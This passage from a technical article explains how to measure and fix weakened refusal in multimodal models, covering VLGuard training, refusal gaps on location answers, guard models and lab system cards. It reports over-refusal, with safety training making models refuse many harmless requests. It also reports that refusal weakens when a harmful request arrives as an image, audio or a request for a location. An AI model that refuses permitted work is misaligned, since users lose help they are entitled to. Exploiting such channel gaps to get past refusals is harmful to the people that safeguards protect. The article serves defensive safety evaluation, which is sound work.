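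z = (28 − 8) / √(28 + 8) = 20 / 6 = 3.33

Chance would produce a result this extreme about once in 1,150 experiments. Wang and colleagues used the exact version of the test, which works directly with coin-toss probabilities and gives about once in 840.

The two refusal rates don't contain this information. A fall from 95% to 90% could also mean that the model newly answered 20 requests and newly refused none, which gives a z of 4.47. The photograph would then only have weakened refusal. Or the model could have newly answered 40 requests and newly refused 20, which gives a z of 2.58. It would then have refused every request it had previously answered, so the photograph would have had a large effect in both directions.

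The team can also use the paired counts to choose which answers to read. The 28 requests that the model answered only with the photograph may share a subject or format. The 12 that it answered both times show a weakness that existed without the photograph.

Some answers will change even when the input stays the same, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The team should therefore run the typed requests twice. If about eight requests change in each direction between two identical runs, randomness could explain the eight new refusals in the example, but not most of the 28 new answers.

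As in the blank-image experiment, the team needs the results for harmless requests to tell whether the model's refusal threshold has risen or the model has become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

A full test plan involves many comparisons, and about one in 20 will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. When Wang and colleagues corrected their channel-switching results for the number of tests, only one of the differences in full compliance remained significant.

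### Repeating the tests after training

The team should repeat the plan after every training run, even one on harmless data. Such training can also weaken refusal, as Roh and colleagues found with speech models. Zong and colleagues removed 247 unsafe examples from LLaVA's training data and trained the model again, but it still answered 22.5% of XSTest's harmful requests, more than twice Vicuna's rate.

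A model still needs these tests when fewer of its weights are trained. A version of LLaVA trained with LoRA modules answered 31% of the same harmful requests, and the fully trained version answered 26.5%. The difference nearly disappeared after the researchers removed the unsafe training examples, so they suggest that models trained with LoRA learn more easily from a small amount of harmful data.

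If the team has access to the weights, it can compare the harmfulness and refusal readings for each newly answered request with and without the photograph. It can then subtract the photograph's average effect on the activations and check whether refusal returns, subtracting a random change as a control. These measurements also show whether a defence that adjusts activations would have a signal to use.

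### Safety training with pictures

If the tests reveal a weakness, the most direct fix is to add examples from the new channel to the model's safety training. Zong and colleagues created VLGuard for this purpose in 2024 and describe it as the first public safety dataset for vision-language models. Its training set has 2,000 pictures, 977 of them harmful. Each harmless picture comes with one safe and one unsafe instruction, so a model cannot learn the right response from the picture alone. GPT-4 with image input generated the instructions and answers.

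The table shows the effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two result columns give the share of harmful inputs the model answered, and the last gives its over-refusal on XSTest, which is text only.

| Additional training | Harmful instructions, harmless pictures | Harmful pictures | Harmless typed requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 72.6% | 8.8% |
| VLGuard alone | 0.5% | 0.0% | 58.4% |
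| VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary visual examples | 0.9% | 0.2% | 19.2% |
| VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary text examples | 1.2% | 0.8% | 18.9% |
| Text-only safety data and 5,000 ordinary visual examples | 85.1% | 56.6% | not reported |

The last row matters most for a team that hopes to reuse its existing safety data. Text-only safety training cut LLaVA's harmful answers to typed AdvBench requests from 6.45% to zero, but it barely helped when harmful instructions came with pictures. Ordinary text examples were as effective as ordinary visual ones at limiting over-refusal. The team may therefore need new pictures for its refusal examples but not for all of its harmless ones.

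The over-refusal rate of 19.2% is lower than the 26% Vicuna had on the same requests before it became part of LLaVA. The training took less than an hour on two graphics processors. It also worked on unfamiliar subjects. A version trained on 500 pictures, none of them about privacy, refused all of the test pictures that involved privacy violations.

VLGuard would probably do worse in general use than these results suggest. The test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, and the team measured over-refusal on XSTest without images. VLGuard pairs every harmful picture with a refusal or an explanation of why the picture is unsafe, so a model trained on it could learn to refuse all questions about such pictures, including the moderator's.

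Newer results suggest that safety training can make models refuse many harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which VLGuard training raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate from 21% to 95% on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests with images that look dangerous. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on VLGuard had partly learned superficial patterns of wording, which led them to miss harm and to refuse harmless requests. Test sets should therefore include several rewordings of each request.

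### Refusing when the answer is a location

Attaching an image encoder often lets a model give new kinds of answers as well as take new inputs. For example, the model may mark an object in a picture with a point or a box, which a robot can then move towards. Shayegani and colleagues call this visual grounding. For each picture and harmful question, they changed only whether they asked for a written answer or a location.

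They tested five models on 15,401 such pairs. On average, the models refused 31 to 59 percentage points less often when the answer was a location than when it was text, depending on the type of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most, refused 93.6% of directly harmful questions when the answer was text but 74.1% when it was a location. The image and the question were the same in both cases, so testing only the inputs would have missed this weakness.

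The team then trained two models to refuse harmful requests for locations. They trained one, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, on 120 refusals, 1,400 harmless requests with the model's own correct answers, and 1,548 ordinary location tasks. These are its results before and after training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm, location refused | 9.7% | 96.5% |
| Direct harm, written answer refused | 78.0% | 92.9% |
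| Robot safety, location refused | 4.9% | 68.9% |
| Harmless MOSSBench requests refused | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| Ordinary location tasks completed | 65.5% | 65.4% |

The training contained no robot-safety requests, so refusal carried over to a new kind of harm. The model refused 97.2% of requests that would harm a person, but it failed to refuse many that would damage property or the robot itself. On harmless requests similar to the training examples, over-refusal stayed below 4%. It increased more on MOSSBench, so a team should also test over-refusal on harmless requests from other sources.

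After training on written refusals alone, the model refused only 1.8% of directly harmful requests for a location, less than before training. The training data contained only 20 refusals, but they were enough to raise the refusal rate for written answers from 78% to 86.5%. When the safety examples asked only for locations, refusal improved for both kinds of answer, but over-refusal on MOSSBench reached 55%, apparently because the safety examples included no harmless questions with written answers.

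Shayegani and colleagues also measured how far requests lay along a refusal direction computed from typed prompts, on a scale where the average harmless prompt is 0 and the average harmful one is 1. In VisionReasoner-7B, training moved harmful requests for locations from 0.08 to 0.49, but harmless ones only from 0.04 to 0.11. Training on pictures therefore strengthened a signal found from text alone, mainly for harmful requests.

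However, a higher reading doesn't necessarily mean more refusals. One trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B had an average reading of 0.56 and refused 86.1% of harmful requests for locations, while another had a reading of 0.50 and refused 93.5%. The team can use the readings to help explain a result, but it still has to count refusals.

Written safety instructions were a poor substitute for training. One prompt instructed Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse dangerous requests and gave it dummy coordinates to return instead of a location. The model refused only 39.5% of directly harmful requests for locations, and it also refused 43.7% of harmless questions that called for written answers, up from zero.

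### Converting the input to text

Another option is to convert the input to text and run a text-based safety check on the result. Speech recognition software can transcribe a recording, and a captioning model can describe a picture. Harmful content is then in text, the form that the original safety training covered.

Xu and colleagues' comparison of captions with pictures gives a rough idea of how much converting images to text helps. LLaVA-1.6 was much safer with captions describing knives than with pictures of them, but it still gave harmful answers to more than half of the captions. Converting the input cannot make a system safer than its text-based check, and it helps only if the caption mentions the dangerous detail. Writing captions also slows the system down, as it did with ShiftDC.

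Over-refusal depends on what the conversion to text leaves out. Background sounds make AOR-Bench's alarming sentences harmless, but a plain transcript omits those sounds, so a text-based check might refuse the sentences by mistake.

Transcripts also omit the speaker's tone, age and any slurring. A system could add labels such as "the speaker is a child", which made Gemini-3-Pro's answers more appropriate in VoxSafeBench. But software would have to detect these traits reliably, and wrong labels could lead to inappropriate refusals.

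None of these experiments ran both harmful and harmless requests through a complete system that converts each input and then judges it. A separate test would be needed to measure how much such a system helps and how often it wrongly refuses harmless requests.

### Separate guard models

A guard model checks requests before they reach the chat model, or answers before they reach the user. Unlike defences that adjust activations, it works without access to the chat model's internals. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, trained guards with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 181,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. The guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

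The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful inputs that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives average F1 scores for detecting harmful requests. The team used Qwen3-Omni, a general model with 30 billion parameters, as a guard for comparison.

| Input | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | Qwen3-Omni |
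|---|---|---|
| Text | 82.0% | 76.9% |
| Images | 92.4% | 47.4% |
| Video | 81.2% | 45.4% |
| Audio | 86.0% | 83.6% |

The improvement was very large for images and video but small for audio. Four of the five image benchmarks share their sources with the guard's training data, so its advantage may be smaller on unfamiliar pictures. But the guard scored only 45.4% on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech, and 57.9% on SafeSora, which pairs text with video, even though its training data included examples from both.

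The averages are a poor measure of over-refusal. Suppose two guards each check 100 harmful inputs mixed with harmless ones. The first catches 80 of the harmful inputs and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. The second catches all 100 but wrongly flags 50. Both have an F1 score of 80%, even though the second raises two and a half times as many false alarms. AdvBench contains no harmless requests, so a guard that flagged everything would match the guard's perfect score on the spoken version. A team choosing a guard should ask for its false-alarm rate on the kinds of input its own users send.

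Zhu and colleagues argue that guards that read transcripts lose information such as hostile tone, urgency and background noise. Their main results don't measure how much this matters, because none of the text-only guards in the comparison received transcripts of the audio. The weak result on MuTox also means that a guard with access to the sound may not use it well.

Guards that check several kinds of input are already in commercial use. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a separate multimodal monitor that checks the user's text and pictures, and then the generated picture. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI also lists a combined analysis of pictures and prompts to detect malicious edits. A combined check can catch requests that independent text and image filters would miss because each part looks harmless on its own.

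### What laboratories report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its public report on the model's abilities and safety tests, briefly covers image input. OpenAI gave the model disallowed requests that combined text and pictures and measured how often it responded safely. The card reports that Astra generally did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score on hateful content was lower than Sol's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

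The section does not describe a text version of the same requests or a matching set of harmless ones, so a reader can't tell whether pictures weaken refusal or whether the model refuses too much.

OpenAI's biology results in the same card are more informative because they cover both harmful requests and over-refusal. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Anthropic also discusses harmful requests and over-refusal together in its assessment of Claude Opus 5. If developers reported both measures for image and audio input, and for a typed version of each request, readers could separate the effect of the channel from the model's general caution.

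In 2024, OpenAI tested speech input by having outside testers hold live conversations with a version of GPT-4o that accepted audio and video. The testers looked for new risks and tested safeguards over several turns. This open-ended testing can uncover problems that a fixed list of requests would miss, but it doesn't produce refusal rates that a team can compare across channels or training runs.

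Reports also need to break results down by type of harm. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, GPT-5.2 had the best overall score on benchmarks that combine images and text, with 92.14% of its responses rated safe. The tested models generally did well when the harm came from combining a picture with a question. But scores fell as low as 44% on memes, where recognising the harm often requires cultural knowledge.
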